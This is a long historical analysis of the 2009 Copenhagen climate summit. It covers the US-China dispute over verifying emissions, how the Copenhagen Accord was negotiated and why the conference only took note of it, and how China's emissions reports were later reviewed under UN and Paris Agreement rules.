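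Combined with the target of halving global emissions, the rich countries' promise would also have limited developing countries. If rich countries emitted 60 units in 1990 and developing countries 40, halving the total would leave 50 units for the whole world in 2050. Rich countries would emit 12 of those after an 80% cut, leaving 38 for everybody else. Developing countries would then have a ceiling below their 1990 emissions, even if no clause mentioned one. Merkel made a similar point, arguing that developing countries would have to cut even if rich countries emitted nothing. Rapp and colleagues thought that He Yafei fully understood this and refused for that reason, since China would have had to restrain its growth.

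Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, then accused China of hypocrisy. He Yafei replied that developed countries had produced more than 80% of emissions over 200 years of industrialization. Obama told He Yafei that he respected him but knew there was a premier "giving you instructions at this stage", and suggested seeking a solution "outside of this multilateral setting". Soon afterwards He Yafei asked for a pause to consult, and Rasmussen gave him forty minutes, until 4:30. There had been several such interruptions. The Fifth Estate's *China the spoiler with disasterous implications* quotes Lynas's description of heads of state waiting while the Chinese delegate telephoned his "superiors".

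Accounts of this meeting differ on who attended. Stern remembered India sending a minister instead of its prime minister, but Rapp and colleagues place Singh in the room. Gibbs said that Obama lost patience at a session where China's climate ambassador, an official junior to the one who had come that morning, represented the country. In the hour and a half of recordings, He Yafei speaks for China. People came and went during the meeting, which lasted about ten hours, so the conflicting accounts could be true of different moments. The recordings don't show whether the group reconvened after the pause. Rapp and colleagues wrote that it did not, while Gibbs said that Obama spent about 45 minutes with it shortly before 7 pm.

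### The meeting with the BASIC leaders

At around 4 pm, by Gibbs's estimate, the White House tried to arrange another meeting with Wen. It learned that Wen was at his hotel and many of his staff were at the airport. Obama's aides also tried to bring together the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa at 5:30, but heard that Singh was at the airport too. The Brazilians were reluctant to come without the Indians, and President Jacob Zuma of South Africa dropped out when he learned that the others might not be there. Wen's staff agreed to a 6:15 meeting, then asked to move it to 7:00.

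While he waited, Obama went around the table in the larger group and discussed a fallback with the European, Australian, Ethiopian and other leaders. If China refused transparency and its three partners followed, the rest would sign whatever they could agree on among themselves. Gibbs thought this threat had brought the BASIC leaders back from the airport, but he also said the four were already meeting separately when Obama made his round, which makes that doubtful. China Daily credits Wen with deciding on a final attempt and calling his partners together while other delegations were drafting announcements of failure. On either account, the four leaders had concluded that going home with nothing would be worse than more talks.

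Obama's arrival at their door became the best-known scene of the summit. The Chinese reporters put it at 6:50 pm, after the scheduled time for his meeting with Wen. In China Daily (2009), he stands with one foot inside the door and asks, "Premier Wen, am I early?" Gibbs denied that the Americans had crashed the meeting. He said they had an appointment with Wen at 7:00 and learned only as they were setting off that Lula, Singh and Zuma were with him. Stern, who walked over with Obama, recalled that they arrived "completely unannounced". These versions can be reconciled, because Wen was expecting Obama but the other three leaders were not, and the Chinese reporters may have been thinking of the original 6:15 appointment.

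Obama sat down beside Lula, with Clinton next to him. Stern and Mike Froman, a White House aide, stood behind them or went to a corner to try out wording with the Chinese. Stern remembered the session lasting 45 minutes to an hour, and Gibbs an hour and twenty minutes. According to Stern, the Americans wanted two things that China had never agreed to: some form of international review of what developing countries reported about their emissions and policies, and a requirement that countries submit their pledges to the UN instead of only announcing them at home. China had accepted both by the end of the session.

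The hardest part was finding words for the review. After a long exchange of proposals, the two sides settled on "international consultations and analysis". "Consultations" recalled both the "consultative-type process" Stern had requested and the "dialogue" He Yafei had offered. "Analysis" went further than the Chinese offer because it meant that people outside China would study the figures, not just hear them explained. Unlike "verification", neither word implies that outsiders can pass or fail a country.

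China Daily reported applause in the room when the leaders agreed on "the wording of some key issues", but did not name the issues. The United States then took the text to the Europeans, and about an hour later they and some others had accepted it. The text no longer contained the long-term emission targets that Merkel had fought for.

Obama announced the deal at 10:30 pm and left before the full conference had voted, citing the weather in Washington. In the White House's *President Obama at Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009), he compared the new procedure to the way the World Trade Organization examines its members' progress on their commitments. He said that if he claimed to have cut emissions by changing mileage standards for cars, others could check whether the standards were in effect. He conceded that the agreement was not legally binding, but pointed out that Kyoto had been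 and that "everybody still fell short anyway".

### The verification clauses

The Copenhagen Accord has different rules for three kinds of commitment:

| Commitment | Who checks | Basis for the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries' emission cuts and climate aid | International reviewers | Existing guidelines, and any that the conference adopts later |
| Developing countries' unaided actions | The country's own authorities, with "provisions for" international consultations and analysis | "Clearly defined" guidelines, not yet written, that ensure respect for national sovereignty |
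| Developing countries' aided actions | International reviewers | International measurement, reporting and verification |

Developing countries also agreed to report on their actions every two years, although the poorest countries and small island states could choose whether to act. Developed and developing countries had until 31 January 2010 to submit their pledges, which the UN secretariat would compile in an information document.

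China won the old quarrel over the Bali sentence. The Accord limited international verification of actions to those that foreigners helped pay for, as China had always said the Bali plan did. It also applied international verification to the rich countries' payments. Since no American public money was on offer, nearly everything China did about its emissions would be unaided, and its own officials would verify it. The pledge remained voluntary, and the Accord had no penalty for missing it.

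The United States gained a regular supply of information and the right to discuss it. China, which had filed at most one national report, would have to describe its actions every two years, and foreigners would analyze the reports under a procedure that China had accepted in writing. Obama could tell the Senate that China's target was on an international list and open to outside questions, which was more than the Bali plan had clearly given him. But the deal did not provide for anyone outside China to verify the target.

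The value of the new procedure depended on guidelines that had not been written. For example, China might report that its carbon intensity had fallen by 20%, and a foreign analyst might suspect that the economic growth figures behind this were too high. The Accord did not settle whether the analyst could ask for the underlying data, visit Beijing to examine it, or publish a conclusion that the reported figure was wrong. It also did not specify whether the analysts would be independent experts or other countries' diplomats. The phrase "provisions for" committed governments to creating a procedure, but China could still argue about every feature of it. Because the guidelines had to respect national sovereignty, China could also cite the Accord itself when objecting to an intrusive rule.

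Obama's description also went further than the text. He told reporters that "we'll know who is meeting and who's not meeting" the obligations. That would be true only if the analysis could compare a country's results with its pledge and reach a finding, and the Accord left this open. Obama seemed aware that he might need other evidence, because he added that the United States could monitor much of what went on by satellite.

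### The night in the plenary

Rasmussen put the Accord to the full conference at 3 am on Saturday 19 December. Many delegates had already learned of it from the internet, since Obama had announced it hours earlier. Rasmussen asked them to read the text, consult for an hour and come back with a decision. Instead the session ran until 2:14 pm, with a long break in the morning.

Tuvalu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, objected first. Its delegate said that announcing a deal before the conference had seen it was disrespectful to the UN, and that the text lacked a scientific basis and any guarantee that Kyoto would continue. He would not accept money "to betray our people and sell our future". Bolivia, supported by Cuba, took offense at having sixty minutes to decide on the lives of millions. It later asked for a 1°C limit on warming, half the Accord's figure. Venezuela pointed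 out that only 25 of 192 countries had helped write the text, and that nobody had given the Danes a mandate to negotiate it. Sudan's delegate called the $100 billion a bribe and compared the Accord's values to those behind the Holocaust, a remark that several governments demanded he withdraw.

The dissenters were angry about who had written the Accord and how little it required of rich countries. None of their objections concerned checks on China's emissions, so the clause that the US and China had disputed for two weeks seems to have troubled them very little.

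The countries that objected were also a small minority. The European Union, Japan and Russia supported the Accord, as did the spokesmen for the African Group, the least developed countries and the small island states. The delegate from the Maldives, which was as threatened by rising seas as Tuvalu, pleaded with other developing countries not to abandon the document. Grenada's delegate, speaking for the island states, said that her prime minister had helped to negotiate it and called the process "sincere and legitimate".

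In practice, adopting the Accord required consensus, because the climate convention's members had never agreed on a voting rule. Since their first conference, they had applied draft rules of procedure without the article on voting. On the opening day of the summit, Papua New Guinea proposed allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority. The presidency consulted governments and reported on 18 December that they still disagreed. The conference would very probably have adopted the Accord the next morning under such a rule, but the need for consensus allowed "five or six parties", by an American delegate's count, to stop it.

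Several delegates looked for a way to keep the text. Nicaragua wanted to circulate it as a miscellaneous paper from the countries that had negotiated it, giving it no more standing than any other government's submission. India refused because its head of government had taken part in the negotiation. Britain proposed adopting the Accord and recording the names of those who objected. Rasmussen concluded that he could not pass the Accord and suspended the session at 8:03 am. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon joined the talks that followed on the floor of the hall. At 10:35 a vice-president of the conference, Philip Weech of the Bahamas, proposed that the conference merely "take note" of the Accord, attach the text to the decision and list the countries that supported it. The delegates agreed.

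The conference took note of the Accord, which meant acknowledging that it existed without endorsing it or instructing the UN climate bodies to carry it out. Each government had to decide whether to associate itself with the text. Australia and others tried to give it more force by invoking an article of the convention under which the conference helps to coordinate measures that its members have adopted. China objected that the members had not adopted the Accord. Its delegate also doubted the legal significance of associating with a text negotiated by a "very small group", although Wen had been in that group the previous evening.

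China eventually associated itself with the accord. Wen said in March 2010 that he had written to Ban and Rasmussen in January to support the outcome, and that China had recently asked the UN to add it to the list. But governments still had to write the guidelines for international consultations and analysis, and if they wanted the guidelines to apply to everyone, they would need consensus at the same conference.

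## Whether the verification dispute caused the failure

People who call Copenhagen a failure can mean four things. The summit produced no binding treaty. Its Accord set no target for global emissions in 2050. The national pledges were too weak to keep warming below the Accord's own limit of 2°C. And the full conference never adopted the Accord. These outcomes may have had different causes, so we need to ask which of them would have changed if China had come ready to let foreign experts review its emissions and its progress on carbon intensity on the same terms as a rich country.

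### Why the dispute looked decisive

Many people at the summit thought the dispute could make it fail. Melinda Kimble, the former US negotiator, had called it the biggest issue among the major emitters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S.-China impasse stalls climate meeting* (2009) reported on 16 December that success "hung in the balance" while Beijing decided whether to let the world "check its books". American Security Project's *Climate change talks enter 'important moment'* reported that Connie Hedegaard, the Danish minister who chaired the conference until that day, said both major players had "serious red lines" on the issue and one was waiting for the other to move. Hultman warned that the dispute could prevent a compromise even if the major emitters accepted one another's targets.

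The dispute put the American offer of money at risk. Clinton described the parts of the deal as "interlocking pieces, all of which must go together", and the $100 billion a year was one of them. But China conceded enough on the last evening for the United States to keep its offer, and the Accord included the pledge.

There is a stronger case that the dispute contributed by delaying the talks. In *After Copenhagen*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Dadush, Eidelman and Smith (2009) concluded that China's refusal of international monitoring "unnecessarily delayed negotiations". But it was one delay among several. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates spent the second week largely on procedure. On Monday the African Group and the least developed countries called for a halt to most of the talks because ministers were neglecting the Kyoto Protocol. An argument over Danish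 drafts took up all of Wednesday. Late on Thursday, with leaders already in Copenhagen, delegates were still debating whether to form a smaller negotiating group.

Verification was one of several subjects without an agreed text. Nine drafting groups worked through Thursday night on subjects such as forests, technology and finance, and most reported at 3 am on Friday that they had made little progress. They had not settled who would sit on the board of a climate fund, how to treat intellectual property, or what part carbon markets should play. Even if China had agreed to everything the Americans wanted on verification, the leaders would still have started the last day without a full agreement to sign.

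### Lynas's accusation and the replies

The best-known case against China hardly concerns verification. Mark Lynas, who had watched the leaders' drafting session, published it in the Guardian three days after the summit, and the Taipei Times (2009) reprinted it. He wrote that "China wrecked the talks" and deliberately humiliated Obama. In his account, China blocked the open negotiations for two weeks and then gutted the closed-door deal, expecting Western leaders to take the blame. Besides removing the 2050 targets, it replaced a 2020 deadline for global emissions to peak with "as soon as possible". It also tried to delete a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C. President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives, with British support, kept the reference in the text, but only in wording that Lynas considered almost meaningless.

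Lynas thought China could do this because it "didn't need a deal", whereas Obama had to show the Senate that he could bring China into a global system. The article never mentions monitoring or verification. If Lynas was right, China did a great deal of damage by refusing numerical targets.

The recordings of the session support him on the 2050 targets. They don't show a plan to shift the blame, the part of his accusation that drew the most criticism. Prospect's *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009) replied two days later that China's role had been "more muddled and complex". It quoted a lawyer on an eastern European delegation who thought the Chinese "simply didn't want to let go of Kyoto", which imposed targets only on rich countries. ALAI's *Echoes from Copenhagen* accepted that China had made mistakes but said it was inaccurate and unfair to portray China as the spoiler. Ritter (2010) spread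 the blame more widely, arguing that almost no major government expected voters to punish it for failure, so none made the necessary concessions.

Scholars also put more weight on confusion and domestic politics than on a Chinese plan. In *China in Copenhagen*, Conrad (2012) argued from interviews with Chinese officials that China's climate policy at home had changed faster than its diplomacy. He concluded that the resulting inconsistencies made an unconstructive meeting worse and left China with "empty hands" like everyone else. In *Cold Climate in Copenhagen*, Christoff (2010) explained the non-binding result by domestic constraints in both China and the United States, which amplified old weaknesses in the UN process. In *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle*, Lin and Buhi (2010) found that both countries had protected their bottom lines and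 that other governments left frustrated with both.

Lynas is a good witness to what the Chinese delegation refused, but Conrad and Christoff explain better why it refused. The criticism of Lynas's article does not undermine one explanation it reports. An analyst who had also sat in on the leaders' meetings told him that China wanted a weak system now so that nobody could demand more of it in a few years. That would explain China's refusal of long-term numbers and its refusal of outside checks equally well. If the analyst was right, the verification dispute had the same cause as the other disagreements rather than causing them, and a concession on verification alone would not have resolved them.

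### The treaty that leaders had already postponed

By the time the summit opened, its host and the leaders of the United States and China, the two largest emitters, had stopped expecting a treaty. On 24 October the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed "one agreement, two steps" to a conference of parliamentarians. Governments would reach a political agreement in Copenhagen and turn it into a legal text afterwards. *The Runaway Summit* (Meilstrup 2010), a history of the Danish presidency based on interviews with its ministers and officials, gives two main reasons for the plan. It allowed the United States to support an agreement before Congress had passed a climate law, and it gave heads of government something they could negotiate in person. Hedegaard and her staff feared that the plan would take the pressure off the Americans too early.

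Rasmussen took the plan to Singapore on 15 November, where Obama and Hu Jintao were attending an Asia-Pacific summit. *Address by Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen at the Climate Session* (Rasmussen, 2009) described an agreement that would be "political by nature", with five to eight pages of text, annexes listing each country's commitments, and a deadline for finishing the legal negotiations. Afterwards the White House aide Mike Froman told reporters that the leaders considered it "unrealistic" to expect a legally binding agreement in the remaining 22 days, according to The Daily Star's *Apec leaders douse hopes on climate pact*. Scientific American's *Climate Treaty Delayed Past Copenhagen Meeting* reported that Danish officials thought the binding details would probably wait for the next summit, in Mexico in December 2010.

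This plan already included verification. Rasmussen told the leaders in Singapore that the commitments in the annexes would come under "a transparent system of measurement, reporting and verification". The Danes were therefore designing an agreement with verification but without legal force, and they would have had that agreement if China had accepted the verification. On 17 December, while the Chinese were still refusing outside monitoring, Todd Stern confirmed that the negotiators were working on an "operational, political accord".

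The main American obstacle was the Senate, which had put off its climate bill until the following year, as PBS (2009) reported when the summit opened. Obama could not promise a legally binding cut that Congress might then refuse to enact. Ratifying a treaty would be even harder because it needed 67 votes. If all 60 Democrats and independents who sat with them had voted for a treaty, including the nine senators who had written to Obama about competition from China, he would still have needed seven Republicans.

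In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that set new limits for rich countries unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. At Copenhagen, China was offering a voluntary pledge. Full verification would have shown senators whether China was keeping the pledge, but it would not have made it the kind of commitment the resolution called for.

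A Chinese concession on verification might still have changed a few Senate votes. Senators from industrial states wanted proof of Chinese action, and after the summit John Kerry welcomed even the Accord's modest terms as a help in passing the climate bill, according to da Costa, in *Copenhagen discord*. The Senate never passed the bill, but the Accord's verification terms were so weak that this is little evidence of what stronger ones could have achieved. At best, a concession would realistically have led to a US climate law some months later, which would have been a step towards a treaty but too late to produce one in December.

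China had its own objections to a treaty. On 9 December five countries, including the United States and Tuvalu, presented proposals for new protocols under the climate convention. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed any new protocol, and even a formal group to discuss the proposals. Brookings' *Climate Change and China's Global Responsibilities* lists China's refusal to support a call for a binding treaty within a year separately from its resistance to verification. China also seems to have been fairly comfortable with Rasmussen's postponement. *Bad COP and Not Much "Hopenhagen"* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023), a Harvard Kennedy School case study, notes that the Group of 77 and China opposed it as a bloc, but that China and Saudi Arabia minded it less.

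### The missing target for 2050

The goal of halving global emissions by 2050 was already in doubt before the Copenhagen summit. China Daily (2009) reported on 16 November that the latest draft of the Asia-Pacific leaders' statement no longer contained it.

As its clash with Merkel had shown, China objected that the number would limit its growth. Meilstrup found that all four BASIC countries were wary of long-term global cuts for this reason. Inspection had little to do with the objection, since nobody could check for four decades whether the world had met a 2050 target. China also had the rich countries' 80% goal deleted, even though that goal would have come under reviews those countries already accepted.

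Accepting verification might even have made China more cautious about numerical targets. Agreeing to an ambitious target is much riskier for a government when foreign experts will publish a report every year on how far behind it is than when nobody will check its progress. If China had agreed to such reports, it would have had another reason to keep the 2050 target out of the text.

The dispute could plausibly have hurt the target in one way. Obama used his meeting with the BASIC leaders to get outside review and a list of pledges. If China had conceded those points a week earlier, he could have spent that hour on the numbers that Angela Merkel wanted. It is unclear what he could have offered in return. A foreign minister from a developing country told Lynas that "the Athenians had nothing to offer to the Spartans", and the Americans had already ruled out public money for China and a larger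 cut in their own emissions. India had also sided with China against the numbers.

### The weak pledges

Before the summit, the Indian environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, complained that rich countries had offered cuts of only 10–15%, while the UN was asking for 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. The pledges that followed the Accord did not close the gap. By the deadline of 31 January 2010, 55 countries with 78% of global emissions had submitted targets or actions. Da Costa reported that the consultancy Ecofys calculated these pledges would lead to 3.5°C of warming. A paper in Nature in April 2010 put the figure at 3°C.

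Most of the important pledges predated the leaders' argument over verification. The United States and China had announced theirs in November, and the Los Angeles Times reported that negotiators were close to agreement on national cuts in the same week that they were stuck on verification. Meilstrup names the size of the American cut, alongside verification, as one of the two main disputes between China and the United States on the last day. The United States would not go beyond 17%. Lynas thought Obama was "obviously prepared to up" the offer, but he cited no evidence. It is hard to see how Obama could have done so, because a bigger cut would have needed a stronger climate bill from a Senate that had not passed the existing one.

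Other governments' pledges were more flexible. The European Union had offered a 20% cut and said it would do more if others did. Some advocates hoped that an American climate law would bring stronger commitments from Australia, Canada and Japan. So verification could have mattered if China had accepted it, a few senators had changed their minds as a result, the bill had passed, and America's allies had then raised their targets. Each step was possible, but all but the first would have happened outside the summit, and the American target would have stayed at about 17%.

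Dadush and colleagues instead blamed the long insistence on binding limits. They thought more countries might have made larger pledges if it had been clear from the start that the pledges would not bind them. This is doubtful for the two largest emitters, because both announced their pledges about ten days after the Singapore meeting had made it fairly clear that they would not be binding. According to a later and more persuasive Carnegie Endowment (2014) commentary, even a summit full of leaders could not deliver ambitious targets unless those leaders were willing to take painful action at home. Dimitrov (2010) made a related point in *Inside Copenhagen*. Dimitrov, who attended as a government delegate, found the failure "worse than our worst-case scenario" but thought that national, regional and local climate policies were steadily gaining speed outside the UN talks.

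### The hosts, the consensus rule and the refusal to adopt

The conference refused to adopt the Accord in good part because of its Danish hosts. Two Danish government offices were pursuing separate strategies. Hedegaard's ministry wanted to build trust within the UN process, while the prime minister's office distrusted that process and wanted to settle the main points among leaders. By the autumn, foreign officials were asking whether they were hearing from "Denmark no. 1 or Denmark no. 2". In October the country's most experienced negotiator, Thomas Becker, who was unusually popular with developing countries' delegates, resigned amid questions about his expenses.

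The prime minister's office had written a compromise text and discussed it with selected governments. The United States, Russia and China said they would not attend a preparatory meeting of twenty to thirty countries unless they received a copy first. Hedegaard warned against circulating copies, but the office sent them. On the second day of the summit, the Guardian published a version dated 27 November. It seemed to abandon the Kyoto Protocol, partly because only half of the proposal had leaked, and developing countries denounced it as a secret deal among rich countries. Yvo de Boer, the UN's top climate official, later told his staff that the Danish text had "destroyed two years of effort in one fell swoop".

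Some of the outrage was for show. China and India had helped to draft the text, according to a source quoted by the Los Angeles Times, and Sudan, whose delegate led the protests, had seen it two weeks before. But most of the roughly 190 delegations had not seen it. When Rasmussen took over the chair on 16 December and the Danes announced that they would present new texts, even Britain and Australia asked them not to. At three in the morning on 19 December, he brought the conference another document written by a selected group of countries.

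Rasmussen also handled the session badly. Dannecker and colleagues report that Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua had submitted their own text, asking to suspend the talks for some months. Under the rules, the conference had to deal with it before Rasmussen could introduce the Accord. When Claudia Salerno of Venezuela tried to raise this, Rasmussen's microphone picked him up saying "I'm not giving them a point of order", and he started to leave. Salerno banged her country's nameplate on the table until her hand bled.

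These grievances mattered because the consensus rule allowed a handful of objectors to stop the Accord. But the rule did not make failure inevitable. A year later in Cancún, the conference adopted an agreement under the same rule, and the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia's objection. The Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, which studied both summits through 55 confidential interviews with negotiators, officials and observers, considered better management a major factor in the change. The comparison is imperfect because the Mexicans could build on the Accord and expectations had fallen. Still, it suggests that a chair whom delegates trust can proceed despite one or two objections, and Rasmussen did not have that trust by 19 December.

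Lynas explained the objections differently. He called Sudan "a puppet of China" and thought China let its allies attack in public a deal it had already weakened in private. Meilstrup also suspected that powerful but silent members of the Group of 77 were letting the objectors cause trouble. If so, China could perhaps have called off the objectors had it been satisfied with the Accord. But this explanation doesn't fit Tuvalu, the first country to object, which had fought China ten days earlier over Tuvalu's proposal for a binding protocol. Bolivia was demanding that rich countries cut emissions by 49% by 2020 and contribute 6% of their GDP to help poor countries adapt. Letting foreign experts review China's emissions would not have led either country to drop its objections.

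### What changed when the dispute ended

The last evening of the summit nearly tested whether the verification dispute caused the failure. If the dispute had been holding back the rest of the agreement, other parts should have progressed once Obama and Wen settled it. Only the Accord itself progressed. The Europeans then accepted it, but it was still non-binding and the 2050 targets did not return. The next morning the conference declined to adopt the text, and the United States went on to submit the same 17% pledge.

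This is the best single piece of evidence about what the dispute caused, but it is limited because China accepted much less than full verification, and only a few hours before leaders went home. An open offer in the first week might have had effects that a vague clause on the last night could not. The judgement also differs somewhat for each outcome.

- **No binding treaty.** Full verification would almost certainly not have changed this. Leaders had postponed the treaty in November, the Senate was not ready to ratify one, and China did not want one. It could at most have improved the chances of a treaty in later years.
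- **No global target for 2050.** It would probably not have changed this either. China objected to the limit on its growth, and outside checks would have made that limit more of a threat. An early settlement would have given the Americans more time to argue for the number, though not much to trade for it.
- **Weak national pledges.** The effect would have been small. The American and Chinese pledges reflected what each government was willing or able to do at home. Some American allies might have done a little more later if verification had helped the Senate to pass its bill.
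- **No formal adoption.** Verification was not what the objectors were angry about, but the delay may have mattered here more than anywhere else. With an agreement between the United States and China by the middle of the second week, Rasmussen might have had a text to show the other delegations days before the vote, and they would have had less reason to complain of an ultimatum. He would still have needed their trust, and some of them would still have found the text too weak.

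The dispute came much closer to preventing any accord that included both of the largest emitters. Clinton had said there would be no deal without transparency, and early on Friday evening Obama was discussing with other leaders what they could sign without China. If Wen had flown home that afternoon, the summit might well have ended without such an accord, and verification would have been the main reason.

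## How China's emissions reports were reviewed after Copenhagen

Obama and Wen had agreed on "international consultations and analysis", and governments spent several years writing the guidelines for it. At Cancún in December 2010, they brought the main elements of the Copenhagen Accord into the climate convention, including this process, which C2ES's *COP 16 Cancun* described as a system to help verify countries' actions. At Durban in 2011 they set deadlines and a procedure, and in 2013 they settled who could do the analysis. China could have tried to block any of these decisions under the consensus rule, but it let them through.

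### The procedure

Under the Durban rules, each developing country had to file a "biennial update report" by December 2014 and every two years after that, though the poorest countries and small islands could file when they chose. Each report covers the country's emissions, its actions to limit them and the estimated effects, its domestic checking arrangements, and the foreign help it needs and receives.

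A team of experts from several countries, drawn from a UN roster, then analyzes the report. The team works on it for a week in Bonn, where the convention has its secretariat, and sends the government written questions. It then shows the government a draft summary, revises it in response to comments, and publishes it.

Finally, other governments ask questions in open session. *Performing accountability* (2021), a study in *Climate Policy*, examined the first four of these sessions, held in 2016 and 2017. Five countries shared a three-hour workshop, and each had about 15 minutes to present its report and 20 to answer questions. Campaign groups could watch but not ask questions.

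These rules settled most of the questions that the Accord had left open. Independent experts first examine a country's report, and then diplomats ask questions about it. The experts can ask for the data behind a figure, but they do so from Bonn, and the government decides what to give them. They assess how clearly the government has reported and whether its inventory methods match those of the UN's scientific panel. Their mandate does not require them to estimate the country's emissions themselves.

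The process must also be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty", and neither the experts nor other governments may discuss whether a country's policies are appropriate. If China reported that it was building a hundred coal-fired power stations, an expert could ask how it had calculated their emissions, but not whether it should be building them. A government faces no penalty for filing a poor report or filing it years late.

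The early sessions were gentle even by these standards. Of the 34 governments that asked questions, the European Union, the United States and New Zealand were the most active, and they asked mainly about inventories and reporting systems. Speakers often began with praise. The chair usually collected several questions before the country replied, which left almost no room for follow-up. *Performing accountability* found the answers generally detailed, but warned that such exchanges could become "ritualistic". China asked questions at all four sessions, and asked more than any other developing country, but had not yet had to answer any itself.

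### China's first two reviews

China had filed one national report before Copenhagen. It filed eight more by the end of 2024, according to *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, a presentation by Gao, Ma and other specialists at Chinese government institutes. The older, longer type is called a national communication, and the new type under the Paris Agreement is called a transparency report.

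| Year filed | Reports | Inventory years | Years from newest data to filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | First national communication | 1994 | 10 |
| 2012 | Second national communication | 2005 | 7 |
| 2017 | First update report | 2012 | 5 |
| 2019 | Third national communication, second update report | 2010, 2014 | 5 |
| 2023 | Fourth national communication, third update report | 2017, 2018 | 5 |
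| 2024 | Fourth update report, first transparency report | 2020, 2021 | 3 |

China filed its first update report on 12 January 2017, two years late. By the end of 2022 it had filed two reports, while the original timetable required five. It began work on the first only after receiving a $900,000 grant in 2015 from the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries. It blamed the lateness of the second partly on a delay in payments from the same fund. The convention entitled China to this help, but China had enough reserves that it hardly needed to wait for it.

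Six experts from Antigua and Barbuda, Georgia, Greece, Malaysia, New Zealand and South Africa examined the first report in May 2017. They found it "mostly consistent" with the guidelines, according to UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China* (2018). China put its 2012 emissions at 11.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. That total leaves out the carbon that forests and other land absorbed.

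The experts also found gaps. China had published only aggregate figures for coal, oil and gas use. It said this was due to the quantity of data, and promised more detail in its next national communication. It had also calculated its emissions from fuel in two ways, from the country's total fuel supply and from what each sector burned, but had not published the difference. When the experts asked, China said the difference was below 5% and too small to report, though 5% of its carbon dioxide emissions from energy was more than 400 million tonnes.

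The experts' most revealing finding was that they could not tell how China verified the results of individual measures, such as a program to refit industrial boilers. At Copenhagen, China had defended its domestic verification as sufficient. It had a system for assessing progress on its carbon-intensity target at national, provincial and company level, and it replied that this system was designed to assess the combined result of all its measures. It agreed to list the verification of single measures among the skills it needed help to develop. The procedure treated this weakness as a training need, which may have made it easier for China to admit.

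The experts sent China a draft in August 2017, received its comments in November and finished in March 2018. China then faced questions in open session on 3 December 2018, at a workshop during the climate summit in Katowice, Poland. The ten countries taking part (UN Climate Change, 2018) shared two three-hour sessions (UNFCCC, 2019). Climate Action Network's *We've Got A Question For You* (2018), a campaigners' newsletter, congratulated China on taking part for the first time. Todd Stern had requested this kind of consultative process in Copenhagen, but China first went through it nine years later, and the inventory discussed was for 2012.

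Eight experts analyzed the second update report in September 2019. UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the second biennial update report of China* (2020) notes several improvements that followed the first team's comments. China had explained which methods it used for each sector, supplied missing data on land use, and stated that its two calculations of fuel emissions differed by less than 5%. To fill remaining gaps, the experts asked for the emission factors China had developed itself, meaning the amount of gas it assumed each unit of fuel or other activity released. They also asked about several gases it had left out and older inventories it had not recalculated. China replied four times that the rules did not require the information and that it had limited staff and money.

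China recalculated its emissions for 2005, the base year of its Copenhagen pledge, using the same methods as for 2014, which made the comparison between the two years fairer. The recalculation raised the estimate of 2005 carbon dioxide emissions by about 7%, from roughly 6.0 to 6.4 billion tonnes. If the figures for later years had stayed the same, this would have turned a 45% fall in carbon intensity into one of more than 48%. The actual effect was probably smaller, because China was also updating other years. Nothing in the UN analysis suggests manipulation, but the experts had no mandate to decide whether the new figure was right.

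### The Paris rules

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced the separate procedures for rich and developing countries with a single one. Article 13 requires every member to report regularly, undergo an expert review and answer other governments' questions (ICAT 2021). The review must still be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" and respect national sovereignty. Negotiators had devised this language for developing countries after Copenhagen, and it now also protected the United States and Europe.

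Governments wrote the detailed rules at Katowice in December 2018. The Chinese delegation played a central role in the talks, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. Countries had to file their first transparency report by the end of 2024 and another every two years, with inventory figures for each year. ICAT (2022) noted in a handbook for Chinese ministries that the rules required better methods, more frequent inventories and more detail. Expert reviews also became somewhat more demanding. According to PATPA's *Technical Expert Review* (2026), a training presentation, reviewers consider whether a country is carrying out and achieving its pledge, check its report against the rules, and identify areas for improvement.

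However, the rules allow a developing country to meet a lower standard on certain points if it lacks the capacity to meet the normal one. The country decides whether this applies. It has to name the constraint and estimate when it will improve, but reviewers are not allowed to question whether it needs the exemption. China used this flexibility widely in its first transparency report.

| Subject | Normal rule | What China did |
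|---|---|---|
| Newest inventory year | Two years before filing | Three years before |
| Earlier inventories | Every year since 1990 | 2005, then every year from 2020 |
| Projections of future emissions | Required | None |
| Expert review of the first report | Experts visit the country | Experts work from one place, without a visit |

The single system therefore leaves much of the old difference in place for any developing country that chooses to keep it. Some of these exemptions are easy to defend for a small state with two or three climate officials, but harder to defend for China, where, by Gao and colleagues' count, 32 ministries and departments and more than 300 experts worked on the report. Even with that many people, China cannot recover statistics that nobody collected in the 1990s.

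### Eighty questions from experts and nineteen from governments

China filed its first transparency report on the deadline of 31 December 2024, according to IEEPA's *China submitted the “First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change”* (2025). China reported that its net emissions in 2021, after subtracting what land absorbed, were 13.0 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 4.3% more than in 2020. Climate Cooperation China, a website on Sino-German climate work, gave the inventory's uncertainty as 7.6%, or about a billion tonnes in either direction. Many of the errors behind this uncertainty repeat from year to year, so the trend is more reliable than the total.

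These figures also allow a rough check on the Copenhagen pledge. The Chinese government announced that carbon intensity in 2020 was 48.4% below its 2005 level, which beat the promised 40–45%. *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (Chen 2026), China's official presentation to other governments, shows net emissions rising 63% over the same period, from 7.6 to 12.5 billion tonnes. The intensity pledge covers only carbon dioxide and the emissions total covers all greenhouse gases, but the two figures are roughly compatible if China's economy slightly more than tripled. The UN teams that analyzed China's first two update reports did not test its figures for economic growth, which are also needed to calculate carbon intensity.

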